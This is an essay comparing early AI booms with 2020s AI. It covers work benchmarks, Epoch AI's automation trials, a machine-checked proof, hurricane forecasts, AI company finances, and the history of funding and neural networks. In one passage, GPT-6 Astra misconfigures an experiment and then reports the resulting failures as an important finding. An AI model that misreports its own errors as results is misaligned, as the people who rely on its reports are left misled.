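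Automatic tests can also reject valid work because, as OpenAI points out, programmers write them to confirm one particular fix, and a different fix that works equally well may fail. METR checked for this by showing the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 problems.

Tests on public projects may also overstate the models' ability, because the code is on the internet and could be in their training data. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on ten tasks, including billing and tax calculations, from private code licensed from companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8% of the time. Ten tasks are too few to support strong conclusions, and Specific Labs designed and ran the benchmark itself.

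### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Together, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

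An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work by itself. Three human evaluators then compare each result with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.2%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explained that US export controls had interrupted the test of Fable 5, and that its first published score, 16.1%, came from 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead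 of the other models.

Part of the rise came from better resources. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved, though a client cares only about what the whole system can deliver.

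The price comparison looks rather like ALPAC's. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, while the professionals charged about $600 on average. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but someone would also have had to look through about six attempts to find each acceptable one.

Checking AI work takes skill. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. Anyone who opened only the picture would have been impressed. Fable 5 did better on this project and on a ring design, but the center judged neither result good enough to hand over as finished.

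The center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. It mostly ranked the models in the right order, but it greatly overstated how much of their work a client could use, an error that favors developers.

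Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones, whereas METR finds that longer software tasks are harder. The agents could not do some tasks that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording, but they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is therefore little help in predicting which of these projects an agent can do.

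The index also doesn't measure how much time the machine saves the person doing the work, which was ALPAC's main question. It counts a project as a failure if a client would reject it, even if a freelancer could have fixed it in half an hour. The low scores show only that agents could rarely replace the freelancer in mid-2026.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early trial in February 2026 in which a researcher there gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them.

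Epoch AI ran a larger test in October, with six models and 11 tasks in graphic design, short research articles, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment planning. According to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded AI models' work by the standards they apply to each other. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

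GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. On a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart with far too much in it, while the human designer had drawn a simple one.

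The models did better at coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work.

By November two newer models were available. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in the new round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

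The two leaders are 17 points apart on these tasks but almost level on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). After using GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly described it in *AI #197* (2026) as highly intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. Epoch AI is one small employer with demanding standards, and 11 tasks can't represent office work in general. But a buyer who chose between these two models by their benchmark scores would have missed a large difference in how well they did this employer's work.

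### A proof, storm forecasts and laboratory code

The strongest evidence that current AI can do real work comes from problems that nobody set as a test. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

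The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines, more than a person could read in a lifetime. People didn't need to read it all, because Lean's checking program is small and well tested. Once it accepts a proof, people need to confirm only that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

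Mathematicians had wanted this result for more than 160 years. Hao Wang's 1958 program could also prove theorems quickly, but they were elementary, and it couldn't identify which ones were important.

Hurricane forecasts can be checked within days against the path the storm takes. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, and the center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. He found that it predicted the storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about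 as well.

This is the kind of field trial that ALPAC wanted. Neither the developer nor the forecasters could choose the storms, and the trial compared the AI with the best existing service. The center's forecasters still issue the official forecast and can disregard the model's prediction if other evidence contradicts it.

The evidence on code at the leading laboratories is harder to interpret. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

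The 88% figure covers everything from a programmer who types one sentence of instructions to one who spends a day rewriting the result, so it doesn't necessarily mean the AI failed. ALPAC could compare post-editing with translation because it had timed both. DeepMind gave no hours with its percentage, so we can't tell whether AI saved its programmers a little time or a lot. About one change in eight went through without that kind of help, in software that a large company depends on.

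Ordinary workers have also begun to delegate small tasks to AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of US workers, a fifth said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common was data analysis, at 7.1%. Given the results of METR's first trial, such answers don't prove that the work is better or faster, but people can report fairly reliably whether they still ask a colleague to do something.

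### Why the results are so uneven

The time spent checking AI output explains much of the pattern. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes *c* hours. The attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If it isn't, the person does the whole job by hand. Using the AI then takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, which is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*.

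At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, using the AI for the median freelance project, which takes 11.5 hours, saves time only if someone can check its work in less than about 1.8 hours. The time a person spends checking a Lean proof hardly grows with the proof's length, so it can be worth making thousands of attempts even if nearly all of them fail. In the 1960s, checking a translation meant reading both the Russian and the English, which took much of the time needed to translate it, so machine translation saved work only if it was almost always right.

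The formula understates the time AI saves because people often repair a poor attempt instead of discarding it. But it also assumes that the checker notices every mistake, which overstates the savings. If an AI succeeds nine times in ten at a ten-hour job, and its work takes an hour to check, the average time falls to two hours. If the checker also misses one bad attempt in ten, and each missed mistake takes 1,000 hours to fix, the average rises to almost 12 hours. The person would then have done better to work alone, unless they make such mistakes themselves. Seampoint, a consultancy, likewise lists the consequences of errors and the cost of verification among the main limits on where organisations can safely use AI.

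Automatic checking also makes a task easier to train on, but AI systems can still fail at it if they don't think of good ideas to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new way of training AI models. The agents could measure how well each idea worked, and they spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Their best results reached 15% of the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper the models had never seen.

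Many jobs also depend on things that the instructions don't mention. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, includes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can avoid tax on up to $250,000 of profit if they have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but it did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past August 2027. A good accountant would have pointed this out, because sales are often delayed.

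Current models have learned most of the general knowledge needed to understand Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen from their training text. The knowledge they lack now is more often local, such as how a company names its files or how much information its designers think belongs in a chart. An employer can write some of this down, and Epoch AI gave its models many examples, but the cluttered chart shows that examples are not always enough.

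### Reviewing AI output and post-editing

AI-assisted work in the 2020s resembles post-editing in the 1960s. Google DeepMind's programmers, METR's maintainers and the Air Force's post-editors all finished work that a machine had drafted quickly, and the time that matters is the time they spent finishing it. METR's first trial had a similar result to ALPAC's, with skilled people gaining nothing on average.

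At the Air Force's translation centre, a post-editor had to correct every sentence by hand, and the program would make the same mistakes on the next page. A programmer today can tell an AI agent what is wrong and get a revised version minutes later. The agent can also run the tests and fix what fails before anyone looks, so it does some of the reviewer's work, which the translation program never did.

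AI in the 2020s has also improved much faster than machine translation did in the 1960s. ALPAC found that ten years after the 1954 demonstration, nobody could produce good general machine translations without an editor. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months. A manager who rejected AI for a task in 2025 would therefore have good reason to try again in 2026 rather than wait years, as a translation office could safely have done in 1966.

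Reviewers now have a harder time noticing errors than they did in the 1960s. Machine translations then were so clumsy that readers knew to distrust them, and a phrase like "the maritime piglets" was an obvious mistake. But GPT-5.5's bathroom picture and GPT-6 Astra's false finding looked like competent work. Bar-Hillel foresaw this problem with smooth but imperfect translations, and reviewers of AI output now face it every day. People who check quickly because the work looks good will overestimate how much time they save.

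### Where AI still works only in the demonstration

The 1954 translation program worked on almost nothing except sentences its designers had chosen. Current AI in mathematics, weather forecasting and programming is not limited in that way. Independent checkers confirmed the proof, the Hurricane Center uses the forecasts on storms nobody selected, and many programmers would rather give up $50 an hour than work without AI. How much time AI saves those programmers is still uncertain, but they are using it on their own projects.

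The 1960s comparison fits much better when an agent has to complete a whole freelance project alone, particularly in design, video and 3D modelling. A developer could fill a page with excellent examples from the Remote Labor Index, but a client who submitted a new project in July 2026 would have had about a five in six chance of getting unusable work. Epoch AI's tests suggest that, for now, the comparison also fits planning research and judging which results matter. Fable 5.2 came out after the July scores, so agents probably already succeed at more freelance projects than those scores show.

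There is little evidence on how well AI performs in most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* collected 29 public benchmarks for AI agents and found that only 208 of 923 US occupations had a task with at least five test questions. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells this kind of data to AI companies and has an interest in finding gaps, but its count agrees with the studies above, most of which concern programmers and are weak evidence about whether AI can help with work such as nursing.

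## Funding, revenue and costs in the 1960s and the 2020s

Tests of AI at work cover only a few occupations, while a company's accounts include every kind of work its customers pay for. But accounts are easy to misread, because customers may pay for AI without paying enough to cover the investment in it. Forecasters also have to ask whether revenue or return on investment has any bearing on when human-level AI will arrive.

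### ARPA's money and its terms

Early funding for AI was small. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, records that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop. In 1957 Minsky and McCarthy started MIT's AI project on a spoken agreement with a military-funded laboratory, which gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. The Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist.

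The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened a computing office under J. C. R. Licklider. Its Project MAC at MIT, mainly an effort to let many people share one computer, had $2.3 million a year. About a third of that, roughly $770,000, went to AI. In 1965 ARPA raised Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. Carnegie's budget also grew far beyond what the Air Force and Navy had provided. According to DARPA, as ARPA is now called, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) received support for the robot Shakey from 1966, two years after Charles Rosen proposed it. Living Internet's *IPTO* says that ARPA's computing office gave each of thirteen research groups 30 to 40 times as much as a normal research grant and let them decide how to spend it.

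ARPA did not make researchers compete for the money or promise particular results. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to direct the project.

A grant on these terms shows that a few well-placed officials believed in the research. It is poor evidence that the research was going well, because ARPA would probably have paid about as much if the research had been going badly. The loose terms don't prove that the research was failing either, since the same office funded successful early work in computer networks and graphics on similar terms.

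ARPA set a clearer target in 1971, when it committed $3 million a year for five years to a programme on understanding speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. A committee under John Pierce, who had also led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation, advised against the programme. Roberts's own advisers, including Newell and Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a few people.

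Five years later, a Carnegie program called HARPY came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, and ARPA's managers and the researchers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. ARPA cancelled the planned second five years. The first five had cost it about $15 million and produced some useful methods.

### Sales and the cost of a useful result

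Companies had more reason than ARPA to ask what they would get for their money. IBM had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, and McCarthy thought the company was likely to pursue AI vigorously. But in about 1960 an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for the field. This was an early warning from a company that could have sold the results, though few outsiders would have known of it.

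The US Office of Technology Assessment called the expert systems of the 1980s "the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research". This is slightly too harsh, because customers could already buy machines that read print in the 1960s. But theorem provers, problem solvers and programs that conversed in English had no significant sales.

Hardly any organisations were paying for AI to run on their computers, and a shortage of computers does not explain this. Thousands of organisations had found that a computer was worth its price. Roland and Shiman report that the government's share of all computers in use in the United States fell from more than half in the 1950s to 10% in 1965 and 5% in 1975, largely because commercial use was growing so fast.

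AI's costs did come down in one sense, although one common explanation is that they never did. If computing power doubled every two years, the rate Moravec gives, the same calculation would need about a thirtieth of the machine time after a decade. Better methods, such as Wang's for proving theorems, reduced machine time further.

The cost of a useful result fell much less than the cost of computing, because most of the money went on wages. Computing made up less than a tenth of what the Air Force paid for post-edited translation. Chemists, geneticists and programmers spent almost ten years developing DENDRAL, and faster computers did not make its rules cheaper to write.

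Early speech recognition took a lot of computing time. In the late 1970s James and Janet Baker, working at IBM, wrote a program that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It used statistics about which sounds and words follow one another instead of a hand-written grammar, and a large IBM computer needed about an hour to decode one sentence. If a sentence takes ten seconds to say, the computer was 360 times too slow for dictation. If computing power doubles every two years, a 360-fold increase takes about 17 years. The Bakers left IBM in 1979, and in 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a dictation program for personal computers with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

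The forecast would have been somewhat harder in 1979, when nobody knew that hardware would keep improving or that the method would work with more words. But a high computing cost was a much better sign than a high labour cost. An observer who knew only that both translation and speech recognition were too expensive would have missed this difference.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

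In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting scientific research of any kind unless it had a "direct and apparent" connection to a military function. Many people at the time thought the military had too much influence over universities. Congress repealed the amendment the next year, but the department kept the changes it had already made to its own rules. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to ARPA's name, making it DARPA.

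Accounts differ on how much money AI lost. According to the National Research Council, funds for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", though officials asked for more reports and more tangible results. Roland and Shiman cite testimony that DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily between 1970 and 1976. Both accounts can be true, because consumer prices rose by nearly half in those years, so a grant that stayed the same in dollars bought about a third less by 1976.

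The conditions on DARPA's funding changed more sharply than the amounts. George Heilmeier, who became the agency's director in 1975, asked anyone who wanted money six questions, including how to measure success and what the "mid-term" exams would be. By his own account, a group of AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions, and he refused. At the start of the 1970s, about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied work. Under Heilmeier, those proportions roughly reversed. He also cut speech research drastically.

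In Britain, the Science Research Council ended its support for AI at all but two universities after the Lighthill report. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the council wanted the cut before Lighthill wrote anything, and the report and the cut therefore should not count as separate pieces of evidence against AI.

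The Lighthill report's effect in America is less clear. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. That hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robots. But Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said of the report that "it didn't affect this country".

These cuts came too late to explain why the best-known forecasts failed. Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967, when ARPA was still funding research generously with few demands, and Gelernter's three-year deadline had passed in 1963. The cuts were also a poor warning sign for later forecasts, such as Minsky's, because a war and a change of director contributed to them as much as the research results did.

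### Was there a "first AI winter"?

Haigh argues that the first "AI winter" never happened. Popular histories often apply the term to the years from 1974 to 1980, when they say money and interest dried up. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

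Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Growth in its use had paused in the mid-1960s, which histories usually treat as a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. Haigh suggests that the idea of a winter comes from the few famous laboratories that had depended on large, informal ARPA grants. Their researchers gave the main speeches and wrote the memoirs.

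This is good evidence against a general collapse, but it measures interest more directly than it measures funding. Joining SIGART cost little, and many of its members worked in other fields. Membership could triple even as a laboratory at MIT or SRI lost a project. Haigh accepts that the elite laboratories may have suffered, and offers his figures as a first step.

Judging by Haigh's figures, growth in the size of a field also looks like weak support for its forecasts. SIGART grew fastest in the years when even McCarthy was admitting that some early predictions had been mistaken. People had many reasons to join, including an interest in hard problems, and few of those reasons depended on human-level machines arriving by a particular date.

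### What customers pay now

AI now has the customers it lacked in the 1960s. The figures below for July to September 2026 come mainly from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
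| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Growth since a year earlier | Almost threefold | About twelvefold |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from a filing with the US securities regulator, while OpenAI's come from news reports based on documents and sources. The companies also count sales made through cloud companies differently. Anthropic includes the whole sale, but OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The actual gap between the two companies' sales is therefore probably smaller than the reported gap.

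Anthropic's "adjusted" result excludes pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. With those included, it made an operating loss of $567 million. Its headline losses are much larger, but they are a much worse measure of how the business is performing. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of a $104 billion net loss over nine months, on revenue of $33.24 billion. Most of that loss came from notes Anthropic had issued that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

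The least reliable figures are annualised run rates, which scale up a month's revenue, or even a day's, to a full year. At the end of September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but the company later told investors that it had ended that month at roughly $50 billion. By the end of November the rate was still about $50 billion, some 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, especially when a disappointing model and strong competitors offer a simpler explanation.

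User numbers are also very large. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Many of these people pay nothing, so the numbers show that AI is popular but not how much they value it. Revenue is better evidence of that value, though some of it comes from startups spending their investors' money.

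Even with those deductions, customers are paying for AI on a scale unmatched in the 1960s. A lack of buyers was one of the clearest financial warning signs before 1973, and 2020s AI does not show it.

### Cheaper answers and more expensive tasks

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than computing costs did in the 1960s. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI found that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold. Better technology and competition both contributed. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026.

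In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to compare the cost of running AI models with human wages. He divided the cost of running a model on a task by the number of hours a person would need to do it. He found some evidence that this hourly cost was rising for the leading models, and that some cost about as much as a human engineer on the longest tasks they could do. His evidence covered only a few models, all older than today's.

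A hypothetical example shows how both trends can hold at once. Suppose a one-hour task costs $5, and the cost quadruples each time the length doubles. A 32-hour task then costs $5,120, or $160 for each hour of human work. If prices fall 50-fold over the next year, the same task will cost about $100, or a little over $3 an hour. By then, though, the record will be a longer task, which will again be expensive.

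The newest results on a chart of time horizons may therefore be too expensive for most employers at first. That delay would matter a great deal if prices fell as slowly as in the 1960s, when computing costs took more than a decade to fall 50-fold. If prices for long tasks are falling at the recent rate, the delay is about a year. Nobody has shown that they are, because Epoch AI measured the price of answering benchmark questions, not of working for days.

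Labour can still be the largest cost, as it was in translation, because falling prices don't reduce the time people spend checking a model's work.

### Whether sales cover the investment

Anthropic's sales roughly cover its current costs, but it has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Nolan reports that long contracts should replace short-term computing that Anthropic now buys at higher prices, so some of the spending would reduce other costs.

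OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It has computing commitments of about $750 billion until the end of the 2020s, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean report that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. If that means the end of 2029, OpenAI's annual revenue of $50 billion would have to slightly more than double every year for its total revenue over the next three years to match the commitments. If it means the end of 2030, growth of about 60% a year would be enough. Either way, nothing would be left for salaries or other costs. Such growth is possible, since OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to September, but two months without growth leave less time to reach the total.

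The companies that build the data centres have promised even more. Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is more than $3 trillion, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't directly comparable with one year's sales. It also overlaps with the other commitments, because cloud companies are building partly in expectation of the payments OpenAI and Anthropic have promised them.

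This overlap is one reason regulators worry. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker can report $10 billion of sales and the developer $10 billion of new funding, although no outside customer has paid either of them. The developer does receive real chips, and the deal works if it later finds customers. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses the value of its investment and a buyer for its next chips.

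In November 2026, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank warned that trouble in one area could spread more easily. The Bank was assessing the danger to lenders and shareholders, who could lose money even if every AI model worked as advertised but arrived later or sold for less than investors expected.

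The sums in the 1960s were too small to cause this kind of harm. After adjusting for inflation, Anthropic's operating expenses for one quarter, $17.5 billion, would have paid for AI research at Project MAC for about 2,000 years.

### What money can show about human-level AI

Strong sales are evidence that AI is useful outside demonstrations, but they are much weaker evidence that it will soon do everything people can. Computers sold extremely well between 1957 and 1967, even though Simon's forecast that a machine would soon be chess champion failed. An investor who bought IBM shares because of his speech would still have done well, since customers were buying computers for faster accounting and would have done so regardless of the forecast.

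Losses are no better as evidence against the forecasts, because competition can pass most of a technology's benefit to customers. The models may therefore improve quickly while AI companies lose money. Someone could believe both that AI shares are far too expensive and that human-level AI is close.

Productivity, the amount that people produce per hour of work, is a more direct measure, because it should rise if AI is taking over a large share of human tasks. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. But construction adds to GDP even if nobody uses the building, so that increase is not evidence that AI works. The weak productivity figures are evidence against any claim that AI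 is already replacing workers on a large scale, but they are of little use in judging a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

Money also affects who makes forecasts and how bold they are. Haigh points out that early AI had few commercial products, so its researchers depended on convincing rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. Today's developers have products, but they still need far more money than their customers provide. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027. The companies' executives may sincerely believe their forecasts, but outsiders should look for support for them from people who are not raising money.

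A loss of funding could also directly cause a forecast to fail. GPS and SHRDLU would have gained little from more computing power, whereas current models have improved largely because developers kept spending more on it. If investors stopped paying for that growth, progress would probably slow, even if the methods still worked. Forlini reports that OpenAI has about $130 billion and expects to spend $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the money would last a little under three years, so anyone who expects human-level AI later than that also assumes that OpenAI and its rivals can keep raising money or earn much more from their customers.

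## How reliably these signs tell failed booms from successful ones

Nearly all the evidence for these warning signs comes from one failed boom. Symbolic AI had hardly any customers in 1965, but the same was once true of several technologies that later spread around the world. If a sign appears as often before successes as before failures, forecasters should ignore it, even if it looks obvious in hindsight. Testing the signs therefore requires other cases, especially technologies that succeeded after looking hopeless and booms that seemed healthy before they collapsed.

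### Technologies that only governments bought

The integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, went on sale in the early 1960s. In 1962 the US government bought practically the whole output, largely for missiles and spacecraft. But the average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to a little over $2 in 1968, and by then private companies were buying more than half of the circuits. The falling price was a much better guide to the technology's prospects than the early lack of private customers.

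ARPA, which funded AI research, also paid for the ARPANET, a computer network that linked its first four sites in 1969. Within a few years researchers were relying on the network for e-mail, but the internet that grew out of it did not fully open to commercial traffic until the 1990s. Researchers' use of the ARPANET was therefore an encouraging sign long before there were any sales.

Other research has taken just as long to become useful. In *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a contribution he made forty years earlier to a field that drones and mobile robots now depend on. It took thirty years to start becoming practical.

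A lack of customers is therefore weak evidence against a young technology. It is stronger evidence when someone has promised a useful product by a certain date, as Dostert did for machine translation.

### "Perceptrons" and the return of neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs (Haigh, *Between the Booms*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021).

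A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is greater than a threshold, *t*. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only when they differ. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ must then meet four conditions:

1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* cannot be negative.
2. When only the first input is 1, the answer must be "yes", so *w*₁ is greater than *t*.
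3. When only the second input is 1, *w*₂ must be greater than *t* for the same reason.
4. When both inputs are 1, the answer must be "no", so *w*₁ + *w*₂ cannot be greater than *t*.

No weights can meet all four conditions, because two numbers that are each greater than *t* add up to more than *t* when *t* is not negative. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert used similar reasoning to show that a perceptron whose detectors each see only a small area cannot tell whether a drawing is in one piece. They chose a drawing that becomes one piece if either its left end or its right end is changed, but not if both are changed. Each change adds enough evidence to turn "no" into "yes", so the perceptron must also answer "yes" after both changes, which is wrong.

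An extra layer solves the two-input problem, because a unit in the middle can detect when both inputs are 1 and subtract 2 from the total. But in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train networks with such layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. One early network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn the two-input task. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly.

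Many people came to see *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert wrote that the book had shown much less, and that more than half of it reported findings in the perceptron's favour. He also admitted to some hostility towards neural networks, because he thought they were wasting money and effort. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official view that researchers had to abandon neural networks owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, whose leaders gained control of funding and authority. If he is right, the widespread abandonment of neural networks was not independent evidence against them.

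An observer in 1969 would have found most of the warning signs in neural networks. They worked on small patterns, nobody could make good use of much more computation, and they had almost no buyers. Experts still had doubts after backpropagation appeared. In 1988 Papert called the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated". Brooks wrote in a trade magazine column that year, reprinted as *AI: great expectations*, that neural networks had rarely accomplished anything beyond a computer simulation. In 1996 commercial machines were using them to read cheques. In 2012 a network called AlexNet easily won a leading image-recognition competition, beating programs that specialists had refined for years.

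### Chess, handwriting and translation

Sceptics were right that the one-layer perceptron would not do what the Navy hoped, but anyone who concluded that neural networks could not recognise images was wrong. Several other tasks from the 1960s were also achieved by later methods after the first ones failed.

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using a search method descended from 1960s chess programs. It examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a program with perfect move ordering could look about seven half-moves further ahead than it could in the same time at a thousand positions a second.

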